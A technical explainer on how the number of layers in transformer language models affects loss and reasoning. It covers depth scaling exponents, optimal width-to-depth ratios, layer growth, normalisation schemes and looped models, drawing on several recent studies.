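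## How loss falls as layers are added

The rate at which loss falls as layers are added gives some indication of what the extra layers do, which a lower loss alone does not. As derived earlier, the depth-related loss should fall as $1/L$ if the layers are averaging and as $1/L^3$ if they follow a fully learned smooth path. The rate is difficult to measure because models with more layers usually also have wider vectors and more training data.

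### Separating depth from width and data

Liu and colleagues, who compared the three accounts, describe the loss as a sum of four terms:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + E$$

Here $m$ is the model's width (how many numbers each token's vector contains), $L$ its number of layers and $D$ the number of tokens it trained on. $E$ is the loss even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. They attribute the width term to fitting too many features into too few dimensions, and the depth term to errors in turning the starting vectors into a prediction.

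The researchers fitted the formula to the Chinchilla models, a family from 2022 that varies in size and training data. They dropped the 40 data points with the highest losses, most of them from early in training, and kept 203. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The formula's predictions were off by 0.4 percent on average, and by about the same on data they had held back from the fit.

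The depth exponent, 1.2 ± 0.3, is the least certain of the three. It is compatible with 1 but not with 3, and it is 2.7 standard errors below 2, the value for a smooth path whose errors all point the same way. When the researchers discounted the first and last layers, which turn the stream much further than the rest, the exponent became 1.1 ± 0.2. When they refitted the formula to 200 resampled versions of the data, the exponents averaged 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. This precision is hard to trust because resampled estimates should scatter around the original 1.2 with a spread of about 0.3. The fits may have stopped before they reached the best values.

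The formula is also an assumption, and it has no term for interactions between width and depth. The deeper Chinchilla models are mostly wider too, which makes the effects of width and depth hard to separate. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, point to the extreme case of the Farseer family, where width and depth are exactly proportional and no fit could separate them. With both exponents fixed at 1, they also found that the formula fitted the Pythia models, but this is a weak test because they estimated three unknowns from six models.

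If the exponent is 1, the depth term is $c_L/L$. Going from 16 to 32 layers then lowers the loss by $c_L/32$, and going from 32 to 64 lowers it by $c_L/64$. The second doubling adds twice as many layers for half the reduction, so each added layer lowers the loss a quarter as much as in the first. With an exponent between 0.9 and 1.5, the second doubling would lower the loss 35 to 54 percent as much as the first. On a fully learned smooth path, it would lower the loss an eighth as much as the first.

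The depth term is also the smallest of the three reducible terms in the loss. Liu and Gore calculate that when a developer allocates compute optimally, the data, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1. Depth then accounts for a sixth of the reducible loss, so doubling the number of layers and changing nothing else would remove about 8 percent of the reducible loss.

### How an unfinished smooth path imitates averaging

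The $1/L^3$ law for a smooth path includes only the error from taking straight steps along a curve. A layer may also have learned the wrong direction, which adds an error of about $1/L$ because that is the length of the step. If these errors are independent, their total squared error is about $L \times (1/L)^2 = 1/L$. They dominate early in training, so the loss then falls with depth as $1/L$, the same rate as under averaging. The steeper law appears only once the layers have learned their directions well.

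To test this, Liu and colleagues trained small student networks with 6 to 48 layers to copy the output of a 128-layer teacher. All the networks had a residual stream and feed-forward steps but no attention. Each student had the same width as the teacher, so only depth limited it.

One kind of teacher had the same weights in every layer, so its vector moved along a smooth path. The other had separate random weights in each layer, so its vector moved like a random walk. A student with fewer layers can't follow a random walk step by step, because the direction at the start of a long step gives no information about the rest of it. At best, each of the student's layers can approximate the whole transformation. The researchers also varied how strongly the teacher's probabilities favoured a few outputs.

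| Teacher | Depth exponent, flat probabilities | Depth exponent, sharp probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth path | About 3 | About 1 |
| Random walk | About 1 | About 1 |

The exponent of 1 in the top right comes from unfinished training. Students learned much more slowly from sharp probabilities, and their loss was still falling when the experiment ended. Language models also learn from sharp targets, since the next token is often nearly certain, so their training could be unfinished too.

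Liu and colleagues consider this unlikely. Their formula has a separate term for training data, so the depth term should describe the error that remains after training, which would fall as $1/L^3$ for a smooth path. But this argument works only if the effects of training and depth are additive. In the students, unfinished training produced an error that shrank with depth, and in a language model some of that error could end up in the depth term.

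Another of their experiments distinguishes the two accounts more clearly. They gave each student layer two feed-forward steps, with the first estimating the halfway point of the move and the second making the move. This is a standard way to follow a curve more accurately. The exponent rose to about 4 with the smooth teacher but stayed at about 1 with the random-walk teacher. If transformers respond much as these students did, a similar change to a language model's layers could show whether there is a smooth path to follow.

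### Why layers might do similar work

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention*, suggest that the softmax function in attention leads a language model's layers to all make similar estimates, which the student experiments don't explain. Softmax turns the match scores between tokens into weights that add up to one, and it can put almost all the weight on a few tokens. Linear attention, a simpler version that theorists often study, uses the raw match scores and can't fully exclude irrelevant tokens.

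The researchers gave small models a list of labelled inputs, followed by a new input. The models had to find the two listed inputs most similar to the new one and average their labels. With linear attention, the loss stopped falling after one or two layers. With softmax attention, whatever the statistical structure of the inputs, the loss fell towards a floor, and its distance from that floor shrank roughly as $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers.

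One softmax layer was enough for an easier task that required copying only the label of the best match. Linear-attention models improved with depth on this task, with exponents from 1.1 to 3.3 depending on the data. An earlier theory, *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), had also linked the depth exponent to the structure of the data. According to Peng and colleagues, softmax weakens that link because the model can find the relevant tokens directly, without first learning the strongest patterns in the data as a whole.

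In their main softmax model, the final prediction is exactly the average of one prediction per layer. Let $A$ be the average squared error of a single layer and $C$ the average product of two different layers' errors. Squaring the average error gives $L$ terms of the first kind and $L(L-1)$ of the second, so

$$\text{loss} = \frac{L A + L(L-1)\,C}{L^2} = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

$C$ is the error that the layers share, which averaging can't remove, while $A - C$ reflects how much they disagree. If $A = 1$ and $C = 0.2$, the loss falls quickly at first and then hardly at all:

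| Layers | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2125 |

Even infinitely many layers would lower the loss by only another 0.0125.

The split is exact, but Peng and colleagues stress that it doesn't imply a $1/L$ law, because $A$ and $C$ can change with the number of layers. It holds even in networks that don't average, if one treats $L$ times a layer's contribution as that layer's prediction. Suppose the right answer is 1, the last layer contributes 1, and every other layer contributes 0. Then $C = -1$ and $A - C = L$, so the loss is zero at any depth. The evidence for averaging is therefore that the measured values of $C$ and $A - C$ both settled at constants as the models got deeper.

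The main model's design also allows little besides averaging. The model has no feed-forward steps, and the vectors of the listed inputs stay fixed, so every layer receives the same information and can't use the results of earlier layers. Peng and colleagues relaxed several of these restrictions one at a time. In most cases the loss still fell roughly as $1/L$, over a smaller range of depths and for one kind of data.

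However, extra depth stopped helping when layers could update the listed inputs and the model had to average 16 labels instead of two. The updates let the model subtract a background shared by all the tokens, so it reached a low loss with only a few layers. Language models can make such updates at every layer, so the experiment shows that softmax attention can produce averaging, but not that it does so in a full transformer.

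### Whether composition could give the same curve

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could also make the loss fall as $1/L$. For example, a model with the functional groups they propose could follow the same law by composing between groups and averaging within them.

They tried to check whether groups grow with depth by repeating their Space Needle experiment on six Pythia models, but only the largest gave "Seattle" enough probability for the test to work. They compared that model with published results for three other models with 28 to 48 layers and judged that each group covers a roughly constant share of the layers. This suggests that deeper models enlarge existing groups instead of adding new ones, but four models with different designs are weak evidence.

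Composition could produce the law without any averaging. Suppose a share $1/L$ of tokens needs more than $L$ layers' worth of dependent steps, and each of these tokens adds one extra unit of loss until the model is deep enough. The depth-related loss is then exactly $1/L$, although every gain comes from a longer chain of dependent steps. Many theories of scaling have a similar structure. As Liu and Gore describe them, the loss follows a power law because some skills are much more common than others and models learn the common ones first. The main evidence against the compositional explanation is that the vectors of almost all tokens keep changing through the middle layers.

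Average loss may also hide composition that matters a great deal. Suppose one token in a thousand needs an extra hop, and a deeper model raises the probability of the right token from 5 to 37 percent. The loss on that token falls by 2, a large improvement, but the average loss falls by only 0.002. The typical error of the Chinchilla fit is 0.4 percent, or 0.01 on a loss of 2.5, so even a gain five times as large could go undetected.

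An average can hide how unevenly added layers help. In Peng and colleagues' experiments with small models, a 256-layer model chose the relevant tokens slightly less accurately than a one-layer model in the easiest cases but much more accurately in the hardest ones. Detecting composition in a language model's loss would require measuring the loss separately on tokens that need a known number of steps.

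### Dividing parameters between width and depth

The inverse law has consequences for design whatever its cause. A transformer has about $N = 12m^2L$ parameters, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more layers and wider ones. If both exponents are 1, substituting $L = N/(12m^2)$ into the width and depth terms gives

$$\frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{12\,c_L\,m^2}{N}$$

This is smallest when

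$$\frac{m}{L} = \frac{c_m}{2c_L}$$

The best ratio of width to depth is thus the same at every size. Width and depth should both grow as $N^{1/3}$, and both terms then fall as $N^{-1/3}$. With eight times as many parameters, a developer would double the width and the number of layers, and each term would halve. The original Chinchilla study found an exponent of 0.34 for model size, close to one third. This agreement is a useful check but not independent evidence, since the width and depth exponents come from the same models.

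From the Chinchilla data, Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, which would mean 64 layers for a width of 4,096. They report that any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 percent. Their formula gives an increase of nearly 7 percent at the ends of that range, but less than 3 percent at half or double the best ratio. A model can therefore have many more or fewer layers than is ideal without a noticeable effect on average loss.

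Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, disagree that the ratio of depth to width should stay constant. They analysed a simplified transformer without softmax, normalisation or the nonlinear part of the feed-forward step. The complexity of the relationships it can represent between two parts of the input rises extremely fast with depth, but only up to a threshold that grows with the logarithm of the width. Beyond that threshold, adding depth helps about as much as adding width. Their experiments with 6 to 48 layers were consistent with this analysis. A deep, narrow model could perform worse than a shallower one at a small parameter count but better at a larger one.

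Levine and colleagues extrapolated from these experiments to recommend 80 layers for a model with 175 billion parameters, but only 95 layers and a width of about 30,000 for one with a trillion. If the ratio of width to depth stayed constant, the trillion-parameter model would have about 143 layers and a width of 24,000.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, reached the opposite conclusion, that depth should grow faster than width. (This is a different team from the one behind the curse-of-depth argument.) They trained models with 152 shapes at twelve sizes, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth they tested rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 20 at 10 million parameters and 40 at 50 million. In their fit, the best depth grows as $N^{0.46}$ and the best width as $N^{0.27}$.

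These models were tiny and processed text byte by byte. For a given number of parameters, a deeper and narrower model also does more computation in attention, which the comparison did not correct for. If the fit held at 70 billion parameters, it would imply almost 900 layers, but the researchers don't claim that it applies to large models.

*The Depth Delusion* favours width instead. It compared two models with about seven billion parameters. The one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 had a loss of 2.298, and the one with 64 layers and a width of 2,816 had a loss of 2.417. This is a large gap, and Liu and Gore's formula predicts a slightly lower loss for the deeper model. The deeper model had 7 percent fewer parameters, but that would explain only a small part of the gap. A more likely reason is that the study used one learning rate for every shape, which may have suited the shallower models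 better. It also trained each model only once.

The four rules differ considerably in what they recommend when the number of parameters grows tenfold:

| Source | Evidence | Depth grows by a factor of | Width grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fit to the Chinchilla models | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Levine and colleagues | Experiments with 6 to 48 layers, extrapolated from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters | 1.4 | 2.7 |
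| Sun and colleagues | Models with 0.3 to 50 million parameters | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| *The Depth Delusion* | Models with 17 million to 7 billion parameters | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Part of the disagreement probably arises because the optimum is flat. Very different shapes have almost the same loss, so small differences in training can decide which one comes out best. *Falcon Perception* (2026) describes a model for images and text with about 300 million parameters. A version with 42 layers scored 54.0 on a classification measure, and one with 20 wider layers scored 53.2. The flatness has limits, since a version with 54 narrower layers scored only 50.0.

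The best balance of depth and width also depends on the design of the layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) compared several designs at fixed parameter counts. The paper's own design did best with moderate depth and width at 400 million parameters, but at 1.6 billion its perplexity kept falling as the model became deeper and narrower. A rival design stopped improving with depth at the larger size. A rule derived from one architecture may therefore not apply to another.

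### Depth in published models

Developers of earlier large models chose width-to-depth ratios in or near the flat range. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a ratio of 128. The ratio is 156 for PaLM, a Google model with 118 layers, and 102 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

The rules imply very different depths for GPT-3. For its number of parameters, a ratio of 64 would mean about 152 layers, while Levine and colleagues recommend 80. *The Depth Delusion* predicts that, at GPT-3's width, adding layers beyond 23 should raise the loss. That limit comes from a logarithmic approximation fitted to much narrower models. The paper's preferred power law would raise the limit from 15 layers at a width of 512 to about 62 at GPT-3's width.

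Benchmark scores support the weaker claim that deeper models do better. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás and colleagues ran a regression on 132 base models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Depth predicted performance after they controlled for the width of the model and of its feed-forward steps (p < 0.0001). The result held when they grouped models by family, so it doesn't come only from some developers building both deeper and better models.

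The regression did not include the amount or quality of training data, and developers often train their larger models with more care. It also differs from the studies of model shape because it holds width fixed, so the models with more layers have more parameters. It therefore can't show whether using the same parameters to widen the model would have worked just as well.

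## Training and design changes that make later layers do more

Comparing trained models can show that later layers do little, but not why. The cause could be the training objective, which rewards accurate probabilities for every token, including tokens that nobody could predict. It could also be the architecture, or the usual practice of training all the layers from the start. Csordás and colleagues point out that the answer matters for looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Looping might help if the cause is the architecture, but it won't if the cause is the objective.

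### Predicting the answer but not the question

To separate these causes, Csordás and colleagues trained a standard transformer and MoEUT, each with 244 million parameters, from scratch on DeepMind Math, a collection of mathematics problems. MoEUT is a looped model whose layers contain many small networks (experts) and use only a few of them for each token. Because MoEUT reuses its layers, anything a layer learns is available both early and late in a forward pass.

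They trained two versions of each model, one to predict the whole text and one to predict only the answer. The question in a math problem is mostly unpredictable, since nothing before "17 × 23" reveals which numbers are coming. A model trained to predict the whole text therefore uses part of its capacity to spread probability over many possible numbers.

The researchers then repeated the residual-erasure test, which shows the last layer at which each token's vector still matters. Models that had not learned to predict the question used more of their layers on the answer. MoEUT did this even when it had learned to predict the question, though to a lesser extent. In all the models, later steps of a calculation used higher layers, unlike in most examples from the fine-tuned Llama model.

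One of these models was an ordinary transformer with a standard training objective, so neither the architecture nor the need to predict unpredictable text prevents a model from using more layers for later steps. Unlike Llama, these models were trained from scratch on mathematics alone. The evidence is thin because the depth analysis covers only four examples.

All the models did well on problems like those in training, but they differed on a harder set with longer chains of multiplication and division:

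| Model | Predicts question and answer | Predicts only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Removing question prediction from training raised MoEUT's score by 27 points and the standard model's by 7. But when both models had to predict the question, MoEUT scored lower than the standard model even though it used more of its depth. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of weight sharing, because MoEUT has experts and the standard model doesn't. Removing question prediction would be hard to apply to general language models, since most web text isn't divided into questions and answers.

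### Growing a model from the middle

Another way to change how layers learn is to add them gradually. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl and colleagues started with four layers and added four at a time until their 1.7-billion-parameter model had 24. At each stage, they copied the middle four layers, inserted the copies in the middle of the model, and continued training so that the copies could diverge from the originals.

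They compared two ways of choosing which layers to copy. MIDAS, an existing method, divides the model into blocks of four layers and copies a whole block. LIDAS, their variant, copies the four layers around the exact middle. The table shows each method applied to an eight-layer model, with the copies in bold.

| Method | Order of the layers after growth |
|---|---|
| MIDAS | 1 2 3 4 **1 2 3 4** 5 6 7 8 |
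| LIDAS | 1 2 3 4 5 6 **3 4 5 6** 7 8 |

The next table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models. It includes LayerNorm Scaling, a change to the architecture, for comparison. The last two columns show accuracy after further training on mathematical web text.

| Model | Loss | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives | Math word problems, after math training | Reasoning primitives, after math training |
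|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.96 | 13.75 | 34.84 | 23.28 | 42.77 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07 | 40.88 | 24.01 | 55.46 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59 | 47.34 | 24.60 | 53.00 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.00 | 44.38 | 17.84 | 50.58 |

Reasoning primitives are small artificial tasks. In an example from *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025), the model must find d given a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b. This takes two lookups, and an easier version takes one.

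Growing the models barely changed the loss but improved both kinds of reasoning score. Extra computation can't explain the improvement, because the grown models had fewer layers for much of their training and trained about 29 percent faster. After the math training, the lead on word problems shrank from 4.8 points to 1.3 for LIDAS, but it grew from 0.7 points to 4.2 in the models with 360 million parameters, so it's hard to say how lasting the advantage is.

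Both grown models also had higher depth scores than the baseline, especially on mathematics, and their later layers changed the top five predictions more, as measured with the tuned lens. On a variable-assignment task like the one above, the baseline reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The added work in late layers seems to have been useful, because the grown models also scored higher on the primitives overall. If they had only matched the baseline's accuracy, needing more layers to reach it would have been a disadvantage.

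### Repeated blocks in grown models

Copying leaves a repeating pattern in the middle of the MIDAS model. Skipping the second layer of a block disrupts later computation most, and the third layer of each block draws on almost everything before it. Kapl and colleagues could swap whole blocks of four layers in this model with a relatively small loss of accuracy, while similar swaps damaged the baseline much more. But reversing the order of four layers hurt the MIDAS model badly. It appears to have learned a short procedure that it repeats several times with small variations.

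We can't tell from the swaps whether a repeated procedure is composing or refining, because dependent steps can be swapped if they are identical. For example, if two blocks both carry out the step "follow the next link", the second depends on the result of the first, but swapping them changes nothing.

Adding layers gradually doesn't always help. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, trained small models to imitate Qwen3-8B. They trained all nine layers from the start or added them in three stages. In the staged version, they placed new layers with random weights on top instead of inserting copies of existing layers in the middle.

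| Design | Loss, all layers from the start | Loss, layers added in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.7603 | 2.7658 |
| Post-norm | 2.7607 | 2.7330 |

With pre-norm, growth made the loss slightly worse, even though the grown models took three times as many training steps. On one batch of text, the last three layers of the grown pre-norm model barely changed their input. With post-norm, which rescales the stream before each new block receives it, growth lowered the loss, and a jointly trained model with a matched amount of layer computation didn't reach as low a loss. These are single runs of a small model, but they suggest that the success of MIDAS and LIDAS depends on how they initialize new layers and where they insert them, rather than on gradual growth alone.

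### LayerNorm Scaling

Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling to make deep layers contribute more. It divides each layer's normalised input by the square root of the layer's number, so the input is half its usual length at layer 4 and an eighth at layer 64.

It isn't obvious that this should make deep layers more influential. Return to the toy case in which all contributions are at right angles, and suppose that a layer which reads a shorter vector also writes a proportionally shorter one. Without scaling, the stream entering layer 64 has length 8 and the layer adds a vector of length 1, so its relative contribution is 0.125. With scaling, the layer adds a vector of length 1/8 to a stream whose squared length is

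$$1 + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{63}\right) \approx 5.7$$

Scaling shrinks the stream to a length of about 2.4, but it shrinks the contribution even more, so the relative contribution is only 0.05. A model can learn larger weights to counteract this, and *LayerRoPE* reports that the learned gains in such models largely undo the fixed scaling.

The measurements by Kapl and colleagues fit the toy case. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the depth score, and the model's predictions settled in earlier layers than the baseline's. Its score on reasoning primitives still rose from 34.84 to 44.38, nearly as high as that of LIDAS, while its score on math word problems fell from 13.75 to 11.00. A model can therefore do better on reasoning primitives while using its late layers less. The primitives may be a poor test of depth, because a model needs few layers for one or two lookups.

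Other designs also keep the stream small, but that alone doesn't show that later layers do more. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) replaces normalisation with a function whose output can't exceed a fixed size. This limits the growth of the stream and makes training about 1.6 percent faster than with a common form of normalisation.

### Larger streams and hundreds of layers

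*LayerRoPE* takes nearly the opposite approach. It lets a model learn how strongly each layer reads from the stream and writes to it, as a function of the layer's number. Counting layers from zero, the strength is

$$e^{\alpha}(l+1)^{\beta}$$

with separate learned values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for reading and writing. (The design also rotates the vector of gains by an angle that depends on depth.) The models learned to read more weakly and write more strongly. At 1.3 billion parameters, the stream ended with four times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model and 14 times that of a model with LayerNorm Scaling.

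Despite their high variance, these models had the lowest loss of the designs tested at every size from 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which suggests that high variance is not what makes deep layers ineffective. The researchers estimate that LayerRoPE reaches the loss of the largest pre-norm model with 3.4 times less computation. LayerRoPE averaged 52.6 percent accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.0 for pre-norm and 50.9 for LayerNorm Scaling. LayerNorm Scaling's gain over pre-norm contrasts with Kapl and colleagues' finding that the two had equal loss. *LayerRoPE* used different data and no weight decay, which may account for some of the difference.

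The paper also tests very deep models, increasing the number of layers from 48 to 512 while keeping the width at 128 and using one learning rate for all designs. These tests include two more designs, Peri-norm, which normalises both the input and the output of each attention or feed-forward step, and DeepNet, a version of post-norm adapted for very deep models.

| Design | What happened as layers increased |
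|---|---|
| Pre-norm | Stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512 |
| LayerNorm Scaling and peri-norm | Got worse beyond 96 layers |
| Post-norm | Training failed from 192 layers |
| DeepNet | Improved at every depth, but its loss stayed well above LayerRoPE's |
| LayerRoPE | Improved almost continuously up to 512 layers |

The limit for pre-norm is less certain than it appears in the table, because the result at 512 layers comes from a single run and a learning rate that suits 48 layers may not suit 512. When the researchers tuned the learning rate for each design and depth, LayerRoPE still had the lowest loss at every depth, and LayerNorm Scaling and peri-norm still got worse beyond 96 layers. They don't name pre-norm among the designs that got worse in the tuned runs.

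These models are also far from practical shapes. A model with 512 layers and a width of 128 has a width-to-depth ratio of 0.25, whereas Liu and Gore estimated the best ratio at about 64. The tests show that a model can keep benefiting from hundreds of layers if its design suits them, but they measure only the loss.

### Sparse models

Muhtar and colleagues tried to make deeper models more effective through sparsity, which they define as anything that reduces how many parts of a model interact. They started with the 32-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters. Its usefulness score, the share of layers that are effective, was 0.53, compared with 0.75 for the 16-layer version.

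Training this model on texts of 4,096 tokens raised its usefulness to 0.59, and then adding stronger weight decay raised it to 0.63. Finally, letting groups of attention heads share some of their computations and replacing the feed-forward steps with mixtures of experts brought usefulness back to 0.75. Accuracy reached 44.1 percent, 4.6 points above the original 16-layer model. A usefulness of 0.75 means 24 effective layers out of 32, twice as many as in the 16-layer model.

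These changes improved both a measure of depth use and task performance. But the 4.6-point gain reflects both the added depth and the other changes, because the 16-layer model in the comparison had none of them. Some of these changes help without added depth. In models with about a billion active parameters, using experts lowered perplexity from 14.52 to 13.82 and raised usefulness from 0.81 to 0.94. For 16 layers, that is a rise from 13 effective layers to 15. The model with experts had seven billion parameters in total, so its lower perplexity isn't surprising.

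Variance also fell in these experiments, and Muhtar and colleagues propose that this caused the improvement. The LayerRoPE results weaken that explanation because they show lower loss with higher variance. Experts give a model more specialised networks to select from, which could make its layers harder to replace regardless of variance.

### Running the same layers repeatedly

Looped models can apply early layers to results computed in later ones, which added layers alone don't make possible. If an ordinary model identifies Lennon at layer 10, it can't go back to look up marriage facts stored in layer 5. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can look up those facts on the next pass. Back-patching did something similar in ordinary models by feeding later results back into earlier layers, but a looped model can learn to use the repeated pass.

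Saunshi and colleagues tested looping on artificial tasks by comparing one layer applied once, the same layer applied several times, and an ordinary model with that many separate layers.

| Task | One layer | One layer, looped | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0% | 99.6% (12 passes) | 100% (12 layers) |
| Following 32 hops through a string | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 passes) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
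| Chained arithmetic problems | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 passes) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

These tasks evidently need depth but few parameters. The hop task is good evidence that loops can compose, because each hop starts from the result of the one before, so averaging several poor guesses would not reveal where a chain ends. Since six passes were enough for 32 hops, the layer probably learned something like the doubling method, in which each pass combines links that earlier passes joined.

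The results are more mixed for language. The researchers trained models on 250 billion tokens of general text. Every model except the one in the second row uses 24 layers' worth of computation.

| Separate layers | Passes | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
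| 12 | 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 8 | 3 | 8.19 | 8.5 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 8.42 | 8.2 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

A second pass through 12 layers lowered perplexity and raised every score without adding parameters. Looping did worse than 24 separate layers on perplexity and factual recall, which depend heavily on the number of parameters. All the looped models did better than the 24-layer model on the primitives. On math word problems, only the model with 12 layers and two passes was clearly ahead of the 24-layer model, so its lead may be partly due to chance.

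Saunshi and colleagues also tried to keep the benefits of looping without losing parameters. They trained a 24-layer model with an added loss term that pushed the weights of successive four-layer blocks to be similar. Perplexity barely changed, from 7.40 to 7.38, but accuracy rose from 29.3 to 36.4 percent on math word problems and from 47.5 to 57.2 percent on primitives. This comparison is cleaner than those with looped models because depth, parameter count and perplexity were practically the same. The benefit depends on the strength of the term, since a weaker version lowered accuracy on primitives to 42.5 percent, below the score without the term. The result may also help explain why MIDAS and LIDAS work, since copying layers gives a model blocks with similar weights.

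More loops brought diminishing returns. In models with four separate layers and up to 12 passes, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the total depth:

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \log D + \beta$$

Doubling the computation from 12 layers' worth to 24 thus adds about as many points as doubling it from 24 to 48. The same formula also fit models with separate layers, where $\alpha$ was larger on most tasks but smaller on the primitives.

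### A looped model with 132 layers of depth

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a larger looped model, with 3.5 billion parameters, and trained it on about 800 billion tokens. It has two layers that read the input, a core of four layers that it repeats, and two layers that produce the prediction. If $P$, $R$ and $C$ are these three parts, the model computes

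$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

where $s_0$ is random and $r$ is the number of repetitions. The core receives the processed input $e$ every time, so it can't lose track of the question. During training, $r$ varied at random around an average of about 32, which corresponds to 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The first attempts show that a model with this much depth may not learn to use it. In one failed run, perplexity was the same with one repetition as with 32, because the core had learned to ignore the result of the previous repetition. The researchers fixed this by normalising the stream before and after each step and lowering the learning rate. Evidently, both architecture and training settings can determine whether a model uses its depth.

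In the successful run, the model solved none of the GSM8K math problems with one repetition of its core and 35 percent with 32. An otherwise identical model, trained with only one pass through the core, solved 1.8 percent after 180 billion training tokens, compared with 9.0 percent for the looped model at the same point. But the single-pass model applied only 8 layers to each token, while the looped model applied 132. The repetitions were therefore useful, but the comparison doesn't show that repeating layers works better than adding separate ones.

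The number of useful repetitions varied with the task. Geiping and colleagues report that about eight were enough for HellaSwag, while accuracy on GSM8K kept improving with more. However, a table in the same paper shows HellaSwag accuracy rising from 49 to 65 percent between 16 and 32 repetitions, so the exact number for HellaSwag is uncertain. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 repetitions when the prompt contained no solved examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 or more examples.

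### Whether loops compose or refine

These gains don't show what the repetitions do. The model wrote out its GSM8K solutions step by step, so it could have improved just by making fewer mistakes at each token. Extra solved examples give it more information to take in, but not necessarily a longer chain of dependent steps.

The design somewhat favours refinement. Geiping and colleagues chose random starting states and repeated access to the input partly because these encourage the core to settle on the same result wherever it starts. Refinement would produce this settling, as each repetition brought the state closer to an answer. But a finished chain of steps would also stop changing, so settling doesn't rule out composition. On some prompts that required numerical reasoning, the state circled instead of settling, which doesn't look like steady refinement.

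The researchers also let the model stop repeating once its prediction had almost stopped changing. It stopped earliest on high-school mathematics and took an average of 3.5 more repetitions on questions about moral scenarios. If the repetitions mainly carried out steps that depend on earlier ones, mathematics would probably need more of them. The number of repetitions may instead reflect how uncertain the model is about its next word. Since the model wrote free-form answers, many of its tokens in mathematics may also have been easy to predict.

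The artificial tasks therefore remain the clearer evidence that loops can compose. In language models, the benefit of looping may also depend on size. *LayerRoPE* trained Parcae, a looped model with the same three-part structure, and compared it with ordinary models that had the same number of parameters.

| Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, looped | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
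| 140 million | 20.28 | 18.66 | 0.083 |
| 370 million | 15.01 | 14.22 | 0.054 |
| 770 million | 12.80 | 12.49 | 0.025 |

The looped models' advantage in loss shrank by more than two thirds as the models grew, but the largest looped model's average accuracy on benchmarks was still about three points higher. That model has 18 separate layers and runs the middle six eight times, for a total of 60 layer applications, so it saves parameters but not computation.

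Each repetition also adds delay, because it can't start until the previous one has finished. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that standard software stores attention data separately for every repetition, so memory use grows with the number of repetitions. Geiping and colleagues limited this storage to four repetitions without lowering their model's score on a conversation benchmark, which saves memory but doesn't reduce the delay.
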